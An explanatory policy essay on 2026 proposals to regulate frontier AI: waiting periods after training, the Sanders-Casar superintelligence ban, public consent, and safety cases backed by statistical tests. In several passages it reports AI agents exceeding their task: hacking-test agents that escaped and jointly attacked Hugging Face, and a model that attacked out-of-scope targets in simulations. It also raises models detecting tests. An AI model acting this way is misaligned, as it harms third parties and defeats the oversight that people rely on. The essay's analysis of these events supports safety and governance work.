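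By 12 September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was more worried about speed. According to the Indian Express, this was because developers were increasingly using AI to build its successors and because the Hugging Face agents had gone far beyond their task. He thought that within six to twelve months, more powerful agents of that kind could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, setting common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and attempting international coordination. Companies could start voluntarily while legislators worked on the rest.

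Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the proposal, but the US and Chinese governments did not. Alberto (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

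The essay of 30 November turned the general aim into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing backed by a power to block, embedded evaluators, a waiting period to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and safety standards that rise with capability. The biggest change since June is that regulators would be able to block training and internal use as well as release. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. He prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, and would let a qualified agency such as CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, set them. Diario TI notes that he gives no values for these thresholds.

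Even this version may not cover the kind of experiment that went wrong in July. A company would have to assess the risks when it began to use a model internally, but a test of hacking skill is an unusual kind of internal use, and a regulator might treat it as part of the assessment instead. Legislators would have to specify whether such tests count as internal use.

Other companies published ideas on the same day. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. They warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was vastly beyond their understanding. Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, according to Ya Libnan. Under OpenAI's thresholds, a company must wait for evidence of adequate safeguards, however long that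 takes, whereas Amodei's waiting period depends mainly on dates.

### How the waiting period would work

When a developer finishes training a model, its engineers can immediately use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. If the new model is better at this than the old one, its successor arrives sooner and may in turn speed up work on the model after that. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

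Some evidence suggests that the cycle has begun. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. Revista EyN's *Anthropic pone un límite al uso de IA* (2026) reports that on 5 November METR, which had access to the company's internal data, estimated that the test results of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thinks the use of AI in research probably explains much of the increase but is unsure how much.

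Amodei's proposed law would keep a much more capable model out of this cycle for 60 to 90 days, or longer if a qualified agency extended the wait. People would use the time to study the model before it influenced the design of another.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. During that period, staff may use the model for safety and security research once Anthropic judges it safe for internal use. Anthropic may lengthen the period later, but it has made no permanent commitment.

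A wait costs a developer less time than its length suggests, because engineers can keep working with the old model. Suppose the new model would let them work *s* times as fast. A wait of *W* days then delays their research by

*W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

If the new model is 1.5 times as fast, a 90-day wait sets developers back 30 days and a 14-day wait fewer than 5. If it is ten times as fast, the same waits set them back 81 days and nearly 13. The rule therefore causes little delay when AI is merely a good assistant and much more when AI is doing most of the work, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it down. The rule also limits how quickly improvements can build on one another. With a 90-day wait, a new model can help build the next one only about four times a year, compared with 26 times for a 14-day wait.

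### Are the waits long enough?

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reports. The arithmetic partly supports him, because at modest speed-ups even a 90-day wait removes only part of the gain. He also objects that Amodei opposes full recursive self-improvement but would let the industry get dangerously close to it. A company whose AI did nearly all the research while a few people approved its plans would not have reached "full" self-improvement, but its staff might no longer understand what they were approving.

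The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher about the 14 days. He had earlier compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. For the sake of argument, he assumes that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI begins to improve itself. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, even if each one delays progress by its full length. Six waits of 60 to 90 days come to 12 to 18 months, about the low end of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Anthropic's 14-day wait would therefore add very little of the time Amodei wanted, although the longer wait might add enough to matter.

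Two investigations from the summer give a rough indication of whether people could learn enough during a wait. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came out 37 days after OpenAI had identified its agents as the probable cause, and OpenAI took several weeks to settle Astra's cyber rating. Either investigation would have fit within a 60-day wait but not a 14-day one.

The exception for safety work could weaken a wait of any length. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and better at engineering. Tech Trenches objects that, under the 14-day rule, Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety work. A law would need to give that decision to someone else and specify how much more capable a model must be before the wait applies. Otherwise a company could train a series of slightly better models, none of which counted as a large advance.

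Other critics doubt that a slowdown is justified yet. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies asked governments to pace frontier development. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, then assessed the letter. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but they say it is much less certain how far this will accelerate AI or how severe the risks will be. They are unsure that pacing would do more good than harm, and they worry that governments would carry it out badly. They would first define the level of automation at which severe risks become likely. If a company passed that level, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This avoids delaying a company that poses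 little danger, but it requires a reliable measure of automation before the danger arrives. A fixed wait is cruder but easier to apply, because an inspector can check a date more easily than a forecast.

### Can anyone judge which models to block?

Amodei's power to block depends on telling dangerous models from safe ones, and Westover and Sheffield, the Common Dreams critics who feared a mere stamp of approval, doubt that anyone can do this yet. The events of 2026 support a narrower version of their argument. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills in July, but it could not have learned from the scores that hundreds of them were about to cooperate in an attack on another company. Other tests detected some dangers in time. The UK institute measured Astra's tendency to exceed its instructions, and OpenAI found a similar problem in GPT-6.1 Astra before release. Finding a problem can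 justify blocking a model, but passing a test is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, especially if it can tell it is being tested.

For that reason, a power to block seems easier to defend than a certificate of approval. Amodei's position on liability would reduce the problem a little. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company that failed to take reasonable care. Passing a government test would then be no defence in court, although the company could still advertise the result. A waiting period largely avoids the problem, because it applies to every large advance and the regulator does not have to find a fault first. The agency needs to judge danger only when it decides whether to extend the wait.

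The same doubt applies to Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Zvi Mowshowitz says the essay does not explain why Amodei thinks he would notice if it could not. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If everyone paused, Amodei's argument that authoritarian states might build AI first would lose its force, and he would have to rely on the benefits of AI and on his belief that developers can make it safe.

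### Who would restrain the regulator?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticises the plan from the opposite direction. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that it makes the regulator a single point of failure, because Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects established companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write rules that keep out newcomers. In his complaint about officials, Le Pogam overlooks the June essay, in which Amodei limited the power to block to four named dangers and asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though he did not explain in detail how that protection would work.

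The Trump administration has already provided an example of what worries Le Pogam. In mid-June, shortly after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, it placed export controls on Fable, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards. The order restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic decided it could comply only by blocking everyone. The administration then appeared to make OpenAI limit access to its Sol model, which eased suspicions that it was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. On 30 June it abruptly lifted the restrictions on Fable after Anthropic had adjusted the safeguards. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* concludes that the government was making up rules as it went along.

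This episode supports Le Pogam's fear of arbitrary officials, but it also supports the case for legislation. The administration used a law written for exports to block a model, without any of the powers that Amodei proposes. A statute could set out which dangers count, what evidence the government needs and how a company can appeal, though it could not guarantee that officials would apply it fairly. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, thinks no such design would be enough for a full licensing system, because AI creates too many kinds of risk for one body to understand, and both the industry and its opponents would pressure that body.

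David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, objects that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of regulation while small makers of custom models cannot, Ya Libnan reports. This objection applies less to Amodei's plan than to regulation in general, because the plan exempts smaller companies. But the exemption leaves a gap. Safety advocates have long warned about small models that anyone can download and alter. As the computing needed for a given ability falls, an exempt company could also eventually build a system that the rules are meant to control.

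None of this is law yet. After the November 2026 midterms, Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, since some Republicans also want regulation. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin expects more agreement on narrower measures, such as requiring companies to protect model weights from theft before they train more powerful models, and perhaps on mandatory incident reports. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would be much harder to pass, so for now Anthropic's 14-day wait remains voluntary.

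## What would be prohibited, and what would lift the prohibition?

Supporters of prohibition want a ban that lasts until some condition is met, rather than one that expires on a set date regardless of what people have learned by then. They disagree about what the condition should be. Some would lift the ban once scientists agree that the technology is safe, others once a new regulator has written its rules, and a few would never lift it. They also disagree about which systems to ban, because it is hard to define superintelligence without including today's models.

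### What each proposal forbids

The best-known proposal is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the project has "strong public buy-in" and there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will carry it out safely and keep the result under control. The institute defines superintelligence as AI capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

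The signatories range from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, and they don't all want the same thing. Bengio described what scientists must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he leaves room for somebody to build it one day. The actor Stephen Fry saw no need for superintelligence. The AI researcher Stuart Russell denied that the statement was a ban "in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. They could all sign because signing didn't commit them to a view on whether the conditions can ever be met.

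The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill from Sanders and Casar, is far more detailed. It contains three prohibitions that work in different ways.

One proposal would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Unlike a prohibition until safety is shown, this ban would remain in force even if a developer proved its system perfectly safe, although a later Congress could repeal it.

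The bill would also pause work on advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the threshold the EU uses to decide which models need extra precautions. It would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

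The third prohibition would probably affect companies soonest. It covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Any one of the six characteristics the bill lists would make a system illegal. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get round restrictions and hack into computers, to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

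Sanders had already proposed a ban that does not require a definition of intelligence. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly ended the halt (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*). Inspectors can identify data centre construction much more easily than they can identify superintelligence. But data centres also serve hospitals, schools and small businesses, so the halt would restrict harmless uses along with dangerous ones. A draft of the bill (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes the Statement on Superintelligence and a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

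| Proposal | What it forbids | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Time: at least six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in |
| Data-centre bill, March 2026 | Building or upgrading AI data centres | A comprehensive AI law that expressly ends the halt |
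| Sanders-Casar bill: permanent ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Only repeal |
| Sanders-Casar bill: precursor ban | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any listed trait | No end date reported; a system that loses the trait is no longer covered |
| Sanders-Casar bill: pause | Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | A fully staffed department with clear rules |

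Only the Statement on Superintelligence makes the end of the ban depend directly on evidence about safety. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill depends on whether an institution exists, and the administration would be setting that institution up. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. An administration with that view could fill the posts quickly, issue lax rules and end the pause without anyone having shown that anything was safe. An administration hostile to superintelligence could keep the pause going for years by leaving a few posts empty. The requirement for approval before deployment would still apply after the pause, but its value would depend on the same officials.

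### When the bill arrived, and what may replace it

The sponsors of the Sanders bill introduced it on 23 September, according to a press release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It is now S. 5493 in the Senate. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and MeriTalk both date the introduction to 3 September, but the sponsors only announced the bill that day. That day's press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out.

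The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety systems group. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the bill and asked for "a more measured approach".

Unfinished bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The next Congress will have Democratic majorities, but the same president will be able to veto its bills. Casar seems to be preparing for that. In November he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone should be a priority and might attract Republicans. He suggested that the restriction should last until there is better control of the situation, which is closer to the Statement on Superintelligence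 than to his own permanent ban. He would first need to define "recursive self-improvement". The term appears once in the existing bill, which, as Reason points out, never defines it.

### Would the ban cover a model that already exists?

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described superintelligence in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Their press release of 23 September describes it as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Matching is easier than exceeding, and a broad range of domains could be well under half of them. Neither version specifies which humans to compare the system with.

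These choices can determine whether a model is covered. Suppose an agency tests a model on 100 cognitive tasks. The model matches or beats the average adult on 90 of them and beats the average adult on 85. It matches or beats specialists in each task on 55 and beats them on 40. It beats every living person on 10. The one-page wording would almost certainly cover this model, whether the agency compared it with average adults or with specialists. The press-release wording would cover it if the comparison was with average adults, but not if it was with specialists. The Future of Life Institute's definition would not cover it, because the model does not outperform all humans at most tasks.

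The same uncertainty would apply to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model with hacking skills that hardly any human can match. A prosecutor who used the one-page wording and compared Astra with ordinary adults would have a strong case that it was already superintelligent. Under the press-release wording, the case would depend on what counts as a domain. If software engineering is one domain and judging whether a friend is upset is another, someone has to decide how many others there are before anyone can tell whether Astra is ahead in most domains.

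A court would go by the wording of the bill itself. Stan describes the bill text as covering a system that beats human performance "in most domains or tasks", which is close to the press release and suggests that the one-page summary overstates the bill's reach. Even this narrower wording might soon cover ordinary commercial products. When the Future of Life Institute published its statement, Bengio said that frontier systems could surpass most individuals across most cognitive tasks within a few years. If the bill's comparison is with most individuals, such systems would meet its definition of superintelligence.

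Congress.wiki reproduces a Senate defence bill that defines artificial general intelligence in almost the same words, as the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, though most people consider it a lower level than superintelligence. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises a 2025 bill that also requires the ability to work autonomously for long periods and the potential to modify itself to get round human control. Far fewer systems would meet all three criteria. That bill also sets up a programme to assess such systems, and a vague definition does much less harm there than in a law that can send people to prison.

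Sanders and Casar would also count a system as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This criterion is closer to what people fear than a count of domains is, but nobody can safely test for it. The wording again varies, with the press release giving the example of overthrowing the federal government and the one-page summary giving "overthrowing or undermining" it. A model that could steal records from several government departments might arguably undermine a government while being far from able to overthrow one.

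For companies, the precursor ban makes much of this argument unnecessary. When they announced the bill, its sponsors said that AI models can already get round restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on their list of precursors, so by their own account the bill would outlaw models that companies have today. Reason makes this point with some force, though its reading of one precursor is open to question. It takes "automate" to cover any model that automates some AI research, but a court could require a model to automate the whole process. At Anthropic, for example, people still direct most of the work even though Claude writes most of the code. Few engineers would want to test the difference in court, however, because the bill's criminal penalties go up to 20 years in prison and apply to people who acted recklessly as well as to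 those who broke the law on purpose. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. A company whose previous model was good at deception or hacking would know that its next one probably would be too.

Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he has praised the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs. Some of the systems he has in mind would be allowed under any reading of the bill, such as a program that only predicts protein shapes and doesn't hack, deceive or write its own code. But a medical assistant built on a frontier model inherits that model's other abilities, and blocking them with a filter might not count as removing them.

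Definitions that rely less on judgement also have drawbacks. A computing threshold is easy to check before training begins, but it covers large harmless models and misses small dangerous ones. Test scores measure ability more directly, but a developer gets them only after building the system that the law forbids. A regulator could also designate models case by case, which is flexible but gives officials the discretion that critics of the Fable export controls complained about. A workable law would probably use a computing threshold to decide who must notify the government and test scores to decide what happens next. Setting the score thresholds would still be hard, but a company could at least find out how the law applied to it.

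### The argument for a ban, premise by premise

The case for prohibition has four premises: superintelligence could do irreversible harm, nobody knows how to control it, developers have strong reasons to build it anyway, and society can end a delay but can't undo a catastrophe.

People who accept the premise about irreversible harm disagree about how likely the harm is. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who signed in support of the bill, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, the OpenAI researcher who signed, made the weaker claim that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should gamble on it. The weaker claim is enough to support the argument. In his debate with Tegmark, Dean Ball responded by asking for evidence of a specific danger before the state forbids anything.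 The best support for that approach is that Ball changed his own mind after OpenAI released o1 and came to back a narrow law before any catastrophe had happened.

Tegmark answers that this works only for technologies that allow more than one mistake. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, takes the same side on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI and wants governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The events of the summer support both sides a little. OpenAI's agents attacked another company and nobody died, so people got a warning, as Ball's approach requires. But the warning was the attack itself, which came after the agents had escaped. If they had been much more capable, the same attack might have been the disaster. Ball's demand for evidence is reasonable when a danger grows slowly enough to measure, as it did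 with biology, but it is much harder to defend when the danger might not become visible until it can no longer be stopped.

Still, "could" is a weak standard for a criminal law. Almost any powerful technology could cause great harm in some imaginable way, and a "precursor" under the bill is anything that could lead to something that could cause such harm. The argument therefore supports banning systems that are close to being dangerous better than it supports banning every trait that might lead to danger.

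The premise about control has the most direct support for superintelligence itself. Nobody has built superintelligence, and the July attack showed that a leading company could not contain much weaker systems. The premise gives less support to a pause on everything trained with 10²⁵ operations, which includes models that millions of people have used without losing control of them. Amodei would add that developers learn how to control AI by studying capable models, so a halt might delay the discovery that would end it. Supporters can reply that researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models. That reply works for the pause but not for the precursor ban, which forbids anyone even to possess such models. Unless the law exempted safety researchers, it would take away the systems they most need to study. A separate question is whether any amount of study could prove that a system is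 safe. If not, the Statement's scientific condition would be impossible to meet rather than just demanding.

On incentives, Sanders's office pointed out in its September announcement that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and claimed that none had taken "meaningful steps" to keep that promise. That was unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training in August, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have halted more work since. But the companies chose when to stop and when to restart, and in February Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. So developers do respond to danger, but they decide how much to give up, and the premise about incentives holds with that qualification.

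The premise about incentives also applies to governments. Trump describes AI as a race that America must win, and officials in a department under him would feel that pressure at least as strongly as a company does. Ball's worry about outside pressure on a licensing body is relevant here too. Advocates of a ban who distrust companies for having a stake in the result need to explain why officials would not have one.

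Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether a delay can be ended. If one country stops and another builds superintelligence first, the country that stopped may not get a second chance. For this reason, some people in the industry told Casar they would accept a mandatory pause only alongside an international agreement. Sanders agrees that the two countries must cooperate, and cites Ronald Reagan, who negotiated nuclear limits with the Soviet Union. His bill would make such agreements American policy, but its pause would begin before anyone had signed one. People would also die if a delay held back medical research. Those deaths would be as permanent as any others, though almost certainly fewer than if everyone died.

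A ban can also remain in force after the reasons for it are gone. The halt in the data-centre bill would last until Congress passed another law, which is hard to do. A review date would reduce this problem. For example, Congress could require a vote every two years on whether to continue the delay. This would make the delay easier to end without requiring anyone to prove that superintelligence was safe.

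Even if all four premises hold, they justify a ban only while nobody knows how to control superintelligence. Casar said in September that Congress should ban "AI systems too powerful to control", and on that reasoning a system that people had learned to control would be legal. A permanent ban needs a further premise, either that no evidence of control could be good enough or that superintelligence would be bad even under control. Some signatories of the Statement believe the second. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and expects it to break the operating system of human civilisation. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls building it immoral. These are arguments about what kind of world people should want, and Sanders and Casar rarely make them.

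### Who would certify "strong public buy-in"?

The Statement's two conditions are scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe and public buy-in, meaning that people are willing to live with it. A system could meet one condition and fail the other. For example, scientists might agree that they can control a machine that does every job better than people can, but the public might still refuse it because they want to keep their jobs.

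Neither condition specifies who would judge whether it has been met. For the scientific one, somebody would have to decide what share of scientists makes a broad consensus and which scientists count, since many of those who know frontier systems best work for the companies that build them. Scientists would also have to agree that superintelligence *will be* developed safely, which means trusting whoever develops it as well as believing that a safe method exists.

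Opinion polls are the obvious evidence for public buy-in, and the Future of Life Institute released a national poll with its statement. In the poll, 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that people can control it safely, 73% supported robust regulation of AI, and only 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. The institute was campaigning for the result it found, and its announcement omits the wording of the questions and the number of respondents. The wording matters because the same person could answer very differently if asked about an "unregulated race" rather than "curing diseases faster".

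Tegmark stretched the poll's results when he said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure covers everyone who did not choose the status quo, which may include people who want slightly more regulation and people who have no opinion. The 64% figure is the best measure of support for the Statement, though it covers only the scientific condition. That clear majority is still significant, because it suggests that public buy-in was missing in late 2025, which is all the institute needs for the ban to begin. The poll doesn't show what would count as enough buy-in to end the ban.

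Polls can also change quickly. In a 2026 survey by the Associated Press, NORC and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% a year earlier, largely because one party's voters changed their minds. That question is about electricity and water, so it isn't direct evidence of opinion on superintelligence. But if opinion on AI can move 12 points in a year, a ban that ended whenever a poll passed 60% could end one year and need to be restored the next. No company could plan around such a rule, and nobody could switch off a superintelligence built after the ban ended if public support then fell.

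The meaning of "superintelligence" has also become less clear. Trump announced in September that American government documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so Americans polled about superintelligence may now think of a chatbot. Future surveys will need to describe the technology in the question, and anyone comparing them with the 2025 poll should check that both describe the same technology.

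A legislative vote has advantages over a poll as a way to certify consent, because legislators can hear evidence, attach conditions and be voted out afterwards. If Congress had to pass a law before anyone built superintelligence, the Statement's second condition would work much like the exit from the data-centre bill. Congress could also wait for an independent scientific body to report before voting, so that popular support could not substitute for safety. However, Congress answers to about 4% of the world's people, and the Statement does not specify whose buy-in it means. No existing institution could count the votes of everyone else, though if superintelligence could harm everyone, people in Lagos and Jakarta have as strong a claim to be asked as people in Ohio.

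## What evidence could show that a system is safe?

A ban that lasts until scientists agree on safety can end only if someone produces evidence that persuades them. Officials who license AI systems one at a time, as the Sanders-Casar bill proposes, would also need evidence that each system is safe. Engineers have long had to supply such evidence for reactors and aircraft, but AI models are harder to test and much harder to understand.

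### When the developer has to show safety

The burden of proof affects how much developers spend on testing. A developer who can sell a model after an inconclusive test has little reason to pay for a more sensitive one. If an inconclusive result keeps the model off the market, the developer has a reason to pay for better tests, but also to choose tests it expects the model to pass. Someone therefore has to set the standard before the results come in.

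*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a rule might work. The regulator lists the kinds of catastrophe it is worried about and sets a maximum acceptable probability for each. The developer must then present positive evidence that its work keeps each risk below that maximum. It isn't enough that nobody has found a problem. The approach is based on nuclear power regulation, where a reactor's designer must show that the expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years.

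Wasil and colleagues also quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights, but the shuttle returned safely each time. Feynman argued that this didn't guarantee the next flight would be safe, because nobody fully understood the damage. An AI developer whose model has run for a year without a disaster is in a similar position unless it can explain why none occurred. Under the proposal, developers would therefore provide evidence about a model's internal workings and training as well as its behaviour, and about the company's own practices, including its security, safety culture and emergency plans.

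### How much risk is tolerable?

Wasil and colleagues suggest, as examples, a probability limit of 1 in 100,000 for each of AI-enabled biological weapons, serious cyberattacks and widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. They don't say what period these probabilities cover, though the total risk depends heavily on it. If the limit of 1 in 100,000 applied to each model each year, ten companies with four models apiece could together create a risk of about 1 in 2,500 a year.

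At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and 27 countries and the EU announced similar plans. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) offers advice on setting these limits. A limit can be based on the computing power used in training, what the model can do, or the likelihood and severity of harm. The last is closest to what people care about, but estimates for rare or unprecedented disasters tend to span a very wide range because they depend on debatable assumptions.

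Suppose experts put the chance that a model causes a catastrophe between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, that estimate doesn't show whether the model passes. Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, which here might mean approving the model only if even the pessimistic estimate is below the limit. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds that err towards caution when data are scarce.

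Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, objects that companies' numerical thresholds lack a rigorous justification. She adds that several models acting together could cause a catastrophe even if each stayed within its own limit. Company frameworks use capability thresholds, which don't include explicit probabilities, but whoever sets one is still deciding how much danger to accept. Stating a probability at least lets other people dispute that decision.

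### What goes into a safety case

A developer that has to meet such a limit must show how its test results support the conclusion that the model is safe enough. Safety-critical industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case contains a claim, an argument for the claim, evidence for each step, and the assumptions the evidence depends on.

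The developer of Larch, the invented model that is excellent at coding, might claim that over the next six months nobody who uses Larch through the company's paid service can get serious help with a cyberattack. The developer needs to define "serious", which could mean help that lets a moderately skilled attacker break into a network that would have defeated the same attacker with older tools. Raman and colleagues recommend this sort of comparison with a base case. Larch is too good at coding for the developer to argue that it lacks the skill, so the developer has to argue that safeguards stop attackers from using it.

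| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Larch and its filters block requests for help with an attack | Professional hackers spend weeks trying to get round them | Real attackers are no more skilled or patient |
| Splitting an attack into innocent-looking requests gives little extra help | Two groups attack a practice network, one with Larch and one with older tools | The practice network resembles real ones |
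| Staff cut off attackers before they succeed | Unannounced drills with staged attacks | Real attacks leave traces in the company's logs |
| Nobody can get a copy of Larch without its safeguards | Outside specialists try to steal the weights | No employee helps a thief |

The last step matters most because the evidence for the other three is irrelevant once someone steals the weights. Critics could not see that dependence in a list of test scores, but a written argument lets them find the weakest assumption and challenge it.

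The case also covers only the use it describes. The developer would need a new case if it later let Larch browse the web on its own.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Some evidence in a safety case is statistical. A developer runs many trials, sees no failures, and wants to know how low the true failure rate must be.

Let *p* be the probability of failure in each trial, and suppose that the trials are independent. The probability of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%, because a model with any higher failure rate would have failed at least once with more than 95% probability. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), which equals 0.05 when *np* is about 3. The bound is therefore

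*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If the model fails once, it takes about 4.7 million trials.

If people use the model a billion times a day, a failure rate of one in a million would still allow 1,000 failures daily. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three billion trials without a failure, as many as three days of use. A computer could generate that many prompts, but the developer would also need a reliable way to judge three billion answers.

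This kind of evidence falls far short of showing that a system meets the limits that Wasil and colleagues suggest. A thousand failures a day is 365,000 a year. If each failure gives someone dangerous help, no more than about one in 36 billion can lead to a catastrophe if the yearly risk is to stay below 1 in 100,000. That may be the case, since most people who get a dangerous answer don't intend to use it, or lack the equipment. But tests of the model's answers can't establish it. The developer would need evidence about what happens after people receive those answers.

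Tests are much better at revealing common faults than rare ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs. At that rate, a test of only 20 runs would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the behaviour. A regulator who has to prove danger can therefore sometimes do so quickly, while a developer who has to prove that a rare disaster won't happen may never be able to run enough trials.

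### Why real trials break the rule

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the developer notices every failure. Each assumption is open to doubt for frontier models.

METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each agent had decided independently, with a one-in-a-million chance of misbehaving, even two attackers would have been extremely unlikely. But the agents were exchanging messages, and agents that run on the same model also tend to share its faults. A thousand runs without misbehavior by such agents may therefore be much weaker evidence of safety than a thousand independent trials.

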